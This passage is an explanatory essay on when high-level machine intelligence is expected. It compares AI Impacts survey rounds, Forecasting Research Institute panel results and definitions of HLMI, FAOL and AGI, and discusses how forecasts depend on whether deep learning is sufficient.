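# When high-level machine intelligence is expected, and how the date depends on the limits of deep learning

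## What is being forecast, and where deep learning comes in

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the companies that build AI systems publish estimates of when it will come, and governments and investors plan around them. Today's leading systems are all built with deep learning, and the people who make the estimates disagree about whether deep learning is enough to reach HLMI.

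The estimates differ by decades. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, unless someone deliberately slows the work down, 2027 would likely bring AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human research team in the world. About a week later, the blogger thezvi gave the same event a somewhat less than even chance in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in December 2024 collectively gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* named 2050, but for a different milestone. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued publicly that the wait will be several decades.

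Forecasters can all look at the same AI systems, and it is not obvious that those who expect HLMI early understand them better or worse than the rest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's progress about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Evidently, people can predict the next year of AI progress well and still disagree widely about the decades after it. Some of the disagreement arises because people use similar names for different events.

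### The events behind the dates

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), from a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, says that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to exclude tasks at which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so the date is the year when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone employs them. Finally, they had to assume that science continues without major disruption, such as a war that halts research.

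Full automation of labor (FAOL) comes from another question in the same surveys. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL is the point at which such machines could be built for every occupation. The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility apply here too.

Respondents to the 2024 survey put FAOL at 2098, 56 years after HLMI. The two dates should be close, since a machine that beats people at every task ought to beat them at every occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a similar gap a year earlier and wrote that they did not know its cause, but they suggested several possibilities. Before the FAOL question, respondents considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they thought would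 be among the last to be automated, and working through concrete cases may push dates back. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or predicted when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, despite the instruction. If they overlooked physical work, some published HLMI dates are forecasts of something narrower than HLMI.

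Readers of the surveys make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey wording rules out that reading.

The term HLMI can also mislead because it once meant something weaker. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined it for a poll of 2012 and 2013 and defined it as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The later surveys require machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified what "most" meant, and had made clear whether they were referring to most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people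 do. Sarma and colleagues give the newer definition in their summary, but attach the older wording to the AI Impacts results in a later chapter. Readers who rely on that chapter will mistake the date for a very demanding event for the date of a much easier one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even looser term. It means AI at human level across a wide range of mental work, but authors define that level differently. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related terms, and settle on systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a tighter definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and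 running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander requires only that AI be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

A system could do all desk work, from tax law to software, better and more cheaply than any person, yet be unable to repair a boiler.

| Milestone | What it takes | The system that cannot repair a boiler |
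|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Every task, better and more cheaply | Fails, since repairing a boiler is a task |
| FAOL, AI Impacts | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Fails, unless somebody could already build a machine for the repair |
| HLMI in the older sense, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | Depends on how one counts "most" |
| AGI, Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work | Depends on the share of physical work in the economy |
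| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Non-physical work only, at up to five times the human cost | Passes, once it is on sale |
| AGI, Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Passes |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues | AI research | Passes, and would pass with much less |

Someone who expects physical work to be automated twenty years after desk work can therefore consistently give an HLMI date twenty years later than their AGI date. The definitions also differ on price. A system that could do every task, including physical ones, at three times the cost of a human worker could be AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but would not be HLMI.

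### Deep learning, language models and scaling

Differences of definition explain only part of the spread. For the rest, one needs to know roughly how present systems work.

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, each of which does simple arithmetic. The first layer takes numbers that represent the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, combines them using its own stored numbers, and passes the results to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces an output. The stored numbers, called parameters, usually start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a program compares the output with the right answer, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts all of them a little in that direction. It repeats this many times with new examples. When there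 is no right answer to compare with, as in a game or a long piece of work, the program can instead use a reward, which is a score for how well the attempt went, and adjust the parameters to increase it.

Engineers do not write the rules that a trained network follows. The method therefore works on problems for which nobody knows the rules, but for the same reason it is hard to predict what a larger network will be able to do.

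A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning system first trained to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers usually train it further on people's judgments of which answers are better, and on tasks whose results a computer can check and reward, such as programming problems. Most current arguments about dates concern LLMs, but deep learning also includes networks that recognize images, play games or steer robots. A person can therefore doubt that LLMs are enough for high-level machine intelligence while believing that deep learning is.

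Scaling means giving the same method more computing power, data and parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system. According to figures collected by Sarma and colleagues, it has grown four- to sixfold a year in leading models since 2010. At fivefold a year, it grows almost ten-million-fold in a decade. Researchers have found that a network's error falls with compute and data according to a power law, in which every doubling removes about the same fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction were 5%, for example, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the compute, would leave about 60% of the original error. Each further gain takes more compute and data than the last, but the power law has held over several orders of magnitude.

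This curve typically shows error at predicting text. Nobody has a comparable law for predicting from that error how well a system could run a laboratory or fix a boiler, and Sarma and colleagues say the relationship between such measures and general intelligence is unclear. The scaling laws could therefore hold for another decade without leading to HLMI.

### A forecast is a spread of probability

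A careful forecast of any of these events is a set of probabilities for different years. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The median date, here 2034, is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The remaining 25% is the tail after 2045, which Alexander attributes mostly to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

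The spread is skewed toward later dates, with the 25% point seven years before the median and the 75% point eleven years after it. Most forecasts of this kind have this shape because the event cannot happen before today but can happen arbitrarily late. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, where respondents could choose any year up to 5000, the median answer for a 50% chance was 2040, but a few very late answers raised the mean to 2081. Neither figure includes the further 4% of respondents who answered "never".

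AI Impacts combines many such spreads to produce its published dates. Each respondent supplies three points, for example the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to these points, which gives a smooth curve that starts from zero in the present and has a long right-hand tail. They then average everybody's curves and find the year in which the average crosses 50%. The 2042 date in the latest survey was calculated this way. Because the fitted curve always climbs to 100% eventually, it can represent the possibility that HLMI never arrives only as a chance that it arrives extremely late.

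Averages of this sort can hide large disagreements between forecasters. If five of ten forecasters expect HLMI between 2028 and 2034 and the other five expect it between 2070 and 2100, their average curve reaches 50% by 2034 and stays flat until 2070. Any year on the flat stretch could serve as the median, including 2050, when none of the ten expects HLMI to arrive. If one forecaster moved to the other group, the median would shift to the early 2030s or the mid-2070s, depending on the direction of the move.

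Some medians also depend on a condition that people tend to omit when citing them. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that most of its panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert's answer was 80%. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's view, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later.

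### The assumption that splits the forecast

One person's forecast can also have a flat stretch like the one between the two camps of forecasters, if that person is unsure about something the date depends on. For HLMI, the leading candidate is the sufficiency assumption, which holds that deep learning can reach HLMI through scaling and step-by-step improvement, without a fundamentally new idea. Sarma and colleagues call a closely related question, whether scaling existing designs is enough for AGI, "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". In their account, people who think current designs are sufficient, with incremental improvements, expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, while people who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. A group in between thinks targeted design changes are needed and expects AGI between the mid-2030s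 and the 2040s. Whether this group accepts the sufficiency assumption depends on how large a change must be to count as fundamentally new.

Any forecast of HLMI can therefore be split into the date if the assumption is true, the date if it is false, and the forecaster's credence, which is the probability they give to the assumption being true. Each date is a probability distribution over years, and the overall forecast is the average of the two distributions, weighted by the credence. Two people may agree on both distributions and still publish medians decades apart because one is confident in deep learning and the other is not. They may also have the same credence but disagree about how long the work will take.

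Whether deep learning is enough for high-level machine intelligence does not determine how soon it will arrive. Deep learning could be enough in principle and still need more chips, electricity or data about physical work than anyone can supply for decades. If an idea is missing, someone might find it next year. Some researchers seem to expect something like this. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% thought it exists already or will within five years, so at least 18% must have held both views.

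The reasons Astral Codex Ten gives for early and late AGI also apply to HLMI, but they affect different parts of the forecast. A worldwide shortage of computing power, which Alexander expects around 2028, would delay HLMI even if deep learning is enough. If AI turns out to be unable to learn continuously on the job, and makeshift notes cannot compensate, that would lower the credence that deep learning is enough, at least if fixing the problem requires a new idea. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research, would bring the date forward if deep learning is enough, and might shorten the search for the missing idea if it is not. Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing view on this last point, that current systems cannot make the conceptual leaps a new design would require. If that view is right, human researchers will have to find the idea themselves, and rapid progress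 in today's systems is weak evidence about how long they will take.

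## When researchers expect high-level machine intelligence

AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly the same questions about HLMI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest survey gave dates of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Producing each date takes several steps, from emailing invitations to averaging fitted curves, and some of these steps can shift the date by more than ten years.

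### From an invitation to three numbers

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team writes to every author it can reach who has published in a fixed list of leading venues, so nobody has to judge who counts as an expert. Up to 2022 the list was two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to about 20,000 people. The team described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about the dangers of AI. It also paid respondents.

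AI Impacts gives each person a random selection of the questions to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. Of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, 1,714 answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Because the questions are assigned at random, each group is still a fair sample of everyone who responded.

Respondents to the HLMI question must assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", as in Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll, so the published date is a conditional forecast. A respondent who sees a 20% chance of a war that stops research for decades has to set that possibility aside, so the year they expect is later than the one they give. It is less clear whether a government-ordered halt to AI development would count as a disruption, and respondents may have interpreted the condition in different ways.

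Respondents then answer in one of two formats. Half are given fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half are given fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimate the probability that HLMI will exist within each. Either way, respondents give three points on the same curve, so the two formats should produce the same forecast.

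The two question formats produce very different dates. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, people who named years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while people who named probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so their published date of 2047 gives both equal weight. One possible reason for the difference, which nobody seems to have tested, is that unsure people settle on moderate numbers in either format. Twenty years sounds like a moderate wait and 30% like a moderate probability, but a 30% chance in twenty years implies a median well beyond twenty years.

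The two formats also gave different answers in the previous round. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports waits of 29 and 46 years. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait fell by twelve years in each format, so the difference between the formats stayed at 17 years. Because the format affects both rounds equally, comparing them can still show whether researchers have changed their minds. The surveys are less useful for estimating the year, since the difference between formats is larger than the change between rounds.

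### From three numbers to one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, so it cannot fit every set of three points exactly.

A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 100 years. The gamma curve with the smallest squared errors in probability goes through the first two points, then reaches 90% after only about 35 years and is practically at 100% by year 100. The median is still 20 years, but the curve nearly eliminates the respondent's 10% chance that HLMI takes more than a century. For most purposes, therefore, the choice of curve affects the tail more than the 50% date.

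Averaging can do more to the 50% date. Imagine three respondents whose medians are 10, 20 and 100 years away, and whose curves are simple ones in which the chance that HLMI has still not arrived halves every 10, 20 or 100 years. There are at least three ways to combine them:

| Method | Third respondent says 100 years | Third respondent says 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Take the middle respondent's date | 20 years | 20 years |
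| Average the curves and find where the result crosses 50% | 23 years | 28 years |
| Average the three dates | 43 years | 343 years |

AI Impacts uses the second method, which gives some weight to people with extreme views without letting one of them decide the outcome. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the first method is better for finding out what a typical researcher thinks. AI Impacts (2024) published Tom Adamczewski's report on analysing such answers, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, between the third and fourth sets of results.

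In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 years (by 2116) and 90% within 200 years. The average of the fitted curves crossed 50% in 2136, twenty years later. Averaging may not explain the whole difference, because the average also includes people who answered in the fixed-years format, whose forecasts tend to be later.

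Averaging also makes the early part of the forecast easy to misread. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. The average would be the same if every researcher had answered 10%, or if one in ten had been certain of it and the rest had ruled it out. The actual answers fell between these extremes and varied very widely. Grace wrote of the 2022 answers that there are "few times and probabilities that someone doesn't basically endorse". Researchers may not realize how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

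### Four rounds of answers

The years in this table are those in which the combined forecast crosses 50%.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (first published as 2059) | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 after exclusions | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The two dates for 2022 come from the same answers. AI Impacts first published 2059. Before the next round, it made small changes to its code and cleaned its data more thoroughly, and the recalculated average reached 50% in 2060 instead. Grace and colleagues therefore use 2060, while Portfolio still gives 2059 in its list of the four rounds. Both 2024 dates in the table come from Portfolio. Respondents gave those answers in December 2024, and AI Impacts published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

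The expected date of HLMI hardly changed for six years. It then became 13 years earlier in little more than a year, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The addition of four venues does not explain the 13-year shift, because respondents from those venues had similar opinions to respondents from the original two. Chance does not explain it either, because among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the difference between 2022 and 2023 was far larger than random sampling would normally produce (p = 0.0001).

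Researchers' answers about specific abilities only loosely fit the explanation that they revised their forecasts after seeing what ChatGPT could do, which OpenAI released between those two rounds. AI Impacts asked about 32 identical tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and on average it moved by one year. Grace and colleagues also compare the answers for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and the expected date had moved later for 15 of them.

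The expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, while the wait for these tasks fell by only one year. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so they could hardly have come 13 years closer, but cutting a ten-year wait by a third would have taken off about three years. Researchers seem to have revised their view of HLMI more than their view of the tasks leading to it. They may have had good reason, if they learned something from ChatGPT about the generality of the method that no single task captures, but a change of mood could equally explain the revision.

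All these answers are now old. When Sarma and colleagues wrote their review in early 2026, the most recent date they had was 2047, from a survey more than two years earlier. The 2042 date replaces it, but its respondents had not seen any of the systems released in 2025 or 2026. The last two revisions both moved HLMI closer, so a survey taken today would probably produce an earlier date, but four data points are too few to estimate how much earlier.

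### Every task and every occupation

The 56-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is harder to explain away than the differences between rounds. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to questions, so something about the questions must cause the gap, not greater optimism in one group. The gap has narrowed from 104 years in 2022, but it is still more than three times the 18-year wait for HLMI.

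One suggestion from Grace and colleagues was that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some of their own data count against this. If respondents had been thinking of physical work, they would probably have named plumbers and electricians among the last occupations to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, and then health care, management, and the arts and media. Of these, only health care involves much manual work. Many respondents apparently thought jobs like their own would be the hardest to automate.

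Respondents' other answers conflict on which of the two dates to take more seriously. AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If each area continued at the same speed, the median one would reach human level in 19 years. Grace and colleagues note that this is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI in 2023 and far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL. However, the comparison favors HLMI less than it appears to, because a single area such as speech recognition can reach human level decades before machines can do everything else. A forecast for one area should therefore be earlier than a forecast for all tasks.

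Mathematics provides evidence on the other side. In the same survey, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, which is three years later than their date for HLMI. But HLMI requires machines to do every task better than people, and that includes working on unsolved mathematical problems. Judged by the respondents' own answers, either the HLMI date is too early or the mathematics date is too late. Different people answered the two questions, but they were again assigned at random. The most likely explanation is that few people consider the hardest things humans do when they read "every task", and instead think of something like a very capable general system. They give later dates when a question makes them consider particular jobs or problems.

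If the two questions describe nearly the same event, both 2042 and 2098 are evidence about when it will happen, and someone who gave them equal weight would arrive at a date in between. Someone who prefers 2042 needs a reason to think that people forecast better when they do not consider specific occupations. One possible reason is that people who examine a single job can easily see what makes it difficult but may overlook a general advance that would remove the difficulty everywhere. The survey does not show whether considering specific occupations makes forecasts better or worse overall.

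### Who answers and who does not

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for the 2024 round. It received 2,052 replies, or about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts' page describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but also lists 2,778 respondents for the previous round.

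Grace argues in the FAQ that a response rate as low as 10% is roughly what one should expect, though she was writing about the 15% rate in 2023. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically reached about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers, somewhat larger than hers, had a response rate of 4%. A low rate is a problem only if the people who answer hold different opinions from those who do not.

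Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarmist views. The article was mainly about the answers on human extinction, but the same bias could affect the predicted dates, since people who worry about advanced AI may also expect it sooner. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but points out that only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. That figure is a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety.

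We can use this limit to estimate how much the group could affect the date. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. If all of the 10.3% had put that chance at 90%, which is surely too high, removing them would leave an average of about 45%. The combined forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. At that rate, the remaining respondents would reach 50% two or three years after 2047.

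Other differences shift the date in the opposite direction. People who studied for their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample would include more of them and give a slightly earlier date.

Staff at the leading AI companies are a more serious omission. Portfolio reports AI Impacts' view that they are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. These staff also have the earliest access to new systems, and their leaders tend to expect human-level AI very soon. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, predicting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all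 things" by 2026 or 2027.

But including more company researchers would change the combined date only modestly. Suppose that they made up an additional tenth of the sample and that all of them were 95% sure of HLMI by 2047. The combined chance for that year would rise from 50% to 54.5%, and the date would move forward by two or three years. The combined forecast would fall to the early 2030s only if company researchers were given most of the weight. That might be right if access to unreleased systems makes their judgments much better than other people's, but it might be wrong because they have chosen to work at companies whose plans depend on rapid progress, and many of them own shares. A higher response rate or a better list of addresses could not settle whose opinion deserves trust.

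Grace writes in the FAQ that "there seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She defends them by arguing that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than unstated ones.

### Other groups, other questions

Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013 shows how much forecasts can vary between groups. They asked four groups when HLMI, in their weaker sense of the term, would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was earliest, as one would expect, among participants in a conference on artificial general intelligence, at 2040. It was 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both the members of a Greek AI association and a group drawn from the hundred most-cited AI authors.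 All four groups answered in the fixed-probabilities format, which gave the earlier dates in later surveys.

The median across all four groups was 2040, almost the same as the 2042 of the latest AI Impacts survey. Expert forecasts have still moved earlier, because the later respondents were asked about a much harder event. When AI Impacts first asked about that event, in 2016, the answer was 2061.

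The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more recent than any of the AI Impacts rounds. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and the institute also questions superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. In the round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median respondent in each group thought 80% likely.

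For a forecaster with those views, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation gives an unconditional median of around 2057.

Surprisingly, the panel's date for AGI is about 15 years later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI. The panel's AGI needs no physical abilities and may cost five times as much as a human worker, so it should be easier to achieve and arrive no later than HLMI. The panel also answered 16 months after the AI Impacts respondents, following a period of rapid progress.

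Differences in the questions may explain part of this. The panel's question has no published instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, so the forecasters could allow for wars and other interruptions. They were also forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist, and experts can argue for years about whether a system meets a definition, particularly one that covers every non-physical occupation. The institute itself blurred this distinction in an earlier round. It asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario matched reality best, and at first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected its report after readers objected, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

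The definition also varies somewhat within the 2026 results. The main text compares AI with professionals at the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes the same event as a system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", and does not mention cost. Beating the best person is much harder than beating someone in the top tenth, so if some forecasters had the footnote in mind, their dates are for a harder event.

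One difference in method, however, probably narrows the gap between the two surveys. The institute reports the median of its members' dates, whereas AI Impacts averages curves. As in the example with three respondents, averaging tends to give a later date when a few people expect a very long wait, so it would probably have made the institute's date even later.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI is improving. The institute asked the experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the research organization METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress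 that the experts expected over eight months had already happened. This makes it harder to argue that the panel's later date, 2050, reflects a better understanding of current progress. The date could still be right, since a forecaster can be too cautious about software tasks this year and still be right about the remaining obstacles to AGI.

The panel's expectations of AI have also risen slowly. The institute asked members to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 means something comparable to the rise of humans. Among members who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

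Prediction markets give earlier dates than either survey. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that the markets' central estimates for AGI lay in the 2030s. In these markets, and on forecasting websites such as Metaculus, people choose which questions to answer and can revise their forecasts whenever there is news. Their forecasts are much more current than those in a survey that takes 21 months to publish, but they come from people interested enough in AI to follow it closely, who may have expected rapid progress from the start. Someone must also be able to decide when the event has happened, so the questions usually depend on particular tests. A system could pass these tests years before it could do every task better and more cheaply than a person, so an early date on such a question is compatible with a much later date for HLMI.

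### Dates that depend on the method

As far as their published results show, none of these surveys collected forecasts of HLMI that assume deep learning is enough, or forecasts that assume it is not. The HLMI question specifies what machines must be able to do, but not how they are built. Each answer therefore combines the respondent's views of both possibilities, which can't be separated afterwards.

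The arithmetic shows why. Let *c* be a forecaster's credence in the sufficiency assumption, *A* the chance of HLMI by 2042 if the assumption is true, and *B* the chance if it is false. The overall chance is

*P* = *cA* + (1 − *c*)*B*.

The AI Impacts survey supplies only *P*, which is 50%. A forecaster who is 90% confident in deep learning could reach that figure with *A* at 55% and *B* at 5%. One who is 60% confident could reach it with *A* at 70% and *B* at 20%, and one who is 25% confident could reach it with *A* at 80% and *B* at 40%. All three would give the same date, but if deep learning stalled, the first would lower their estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2042 to little more than 5%, and the third would lower theirs to about 40%.

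Researchers who expect high-level machine intelligence early don't necessarily think deep learning is sufficient to produce it, since they may expect a missing idea to be found soon. Researchers who do think it is sufficient may still expect the work to take decades.

Some survey questions come close to asking how the date depends on the limits of deep learning. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate how much AI progress would have been lost if only half as much of some input had been available over the previous decade. They thought that progress would have suffered most from halving the fall in computing costs, and least from halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms, although they considered every input important. These answers concern a decade in which deep learning was already working. An input that mattered less then could be decisive if the method reached a limit,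 so the answers are not clear support for scaling over new ideas. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered 0% or 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2026 which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but a list of factors does not show how far each would move the date.

In the small poll that Playtech reported, the news outlet Cybernews asked the same people when they expect AGI and whether it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The published totals are consistent with almost any relationship between the two answers. Among those who consider current methods sufficient, the share who believe that AGI already exists or will exist within five years could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. This group may even expect AGI later than the other respondents do.

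Cybernews could narrow this down by publishing each respondent's answers to both questions. That would still compare different people, who may disagree about chips, robots and many other things besides deep learning. Getting conditional dates would require asking each person how likely it is that deep learning is enough, when HLMI would arrive if it is, and when it would arrive if it is not.

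## What "deep learning is enough" can mean, and who believes it

To estimate how likely deep learning is to be enough for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), people must first decide how much today's systems can change before they would say deep learning was not enough. Two people who agree on every technical point can give opposite answers because they allow different amounts of change. Polls look contradictory mainly because their wordings differ in the same way.

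### Four readings

The strictest reading of "deep learning is enough" is that developers can reach high-level machine intelligence by keeping today's methods for building large language models (LLMs) and using more text, parameters, computing power and tasks with checkable answers.

A looser reading is that LLMs are enough if developers can also make improvements of the size they make every year, such as cleaner data, better rewards or a more efficient way of handling long documents.

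An even looser claim is that deep learning is enough but may need a new architecture, meaning a different internal design for the network. The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, was a change of this kind when Google researchers published it in 2017. The new network would still have many layers and learn by adjusting its parameters.

On the loosest reading, "deep learning is enough" means only that deep learning is one part of a mixed system. Other parts may use symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and logical relationships.

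Each reading permits everything that the stricter ones permit, so a consistent person will consider it at least as probable as any stricter one. Someone might put the chance that larger LLMs are enough at 10%, improved LLMs at 40%, deep learning with a new architecture at 80% and a mixed system at 95%. A pollster could record this person as a firm skeptic or a firm believer, depending on the wording of the question.

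The readings can be hard to tell apart, and memory is an example. Developers normally fix an LLM's parameters when training ends. After that, the model can use whatever is in its context window (the text it takes in at one time), but it retains nothing once that text is gone, whereas a human employee gets better at a job over months. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), had 24 experienced researchers review the state of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel counted continual learning and memory of particular events among the things current designs lack.

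Suppose a company starts selling an LLM that remembers its work and improves with experience. Its engineers could have built it in at least four ways.

| Reading that covers it | How the LLM gains lasting memory | Is it a new paradigm? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger LLMs | Its context window is long enough to hold years of work | No |
| Improved LLMs | The company retrains it every night on the day's work | No |
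| New architecture | Part of the network changes its own parameters while it works | Possibly, of the size of the transformer |
| Mixed system | It stores facts in a database, and a program applies logical rules to them | Possibly, if the rules do much of the thinking |

A customer might not notice any difference between the four. A researcher who says that LLMs cannot reach HLMI without lasting memory has not said whether deep learning is enough, because that depends on what it takes to add the memory. None of the four would be a new paradigm on the scale of deep learning, since each still relies heavily on a trained network of many layers.

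The sufficiency assumption is that HLMI doesn't need a fundamentally new idea. It is true if larger or improved LLMs are enough. If HLMI needs a new architecture, such as a network that changes its own parameters, whether the assumption is true depends on how researchers find it. The assumption holds if they reach it through a series of designs, each working slightly better than the last, but not if nothing works until somebody has an idea that nobody was looking for. The finished network could be the same in both cases, but its arrival is much harder to predict in the second, because a company can assign more engineers to a known line of work but not to an idea that nobody has had.

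LLMs could be enough for all desk work and still not be enough for HLMI, which also includes physical work. The AAAI panel saw no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level ability. It left open whether developers can train one network to do everything from seeing to moving, or will have to combine AI with control theory, the older mathematics of steering machines. A robot whose movements depended on hand-written control equations would be a mixed system, even if an LLM made all its plans.

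### How much of a mixed system is deep learning

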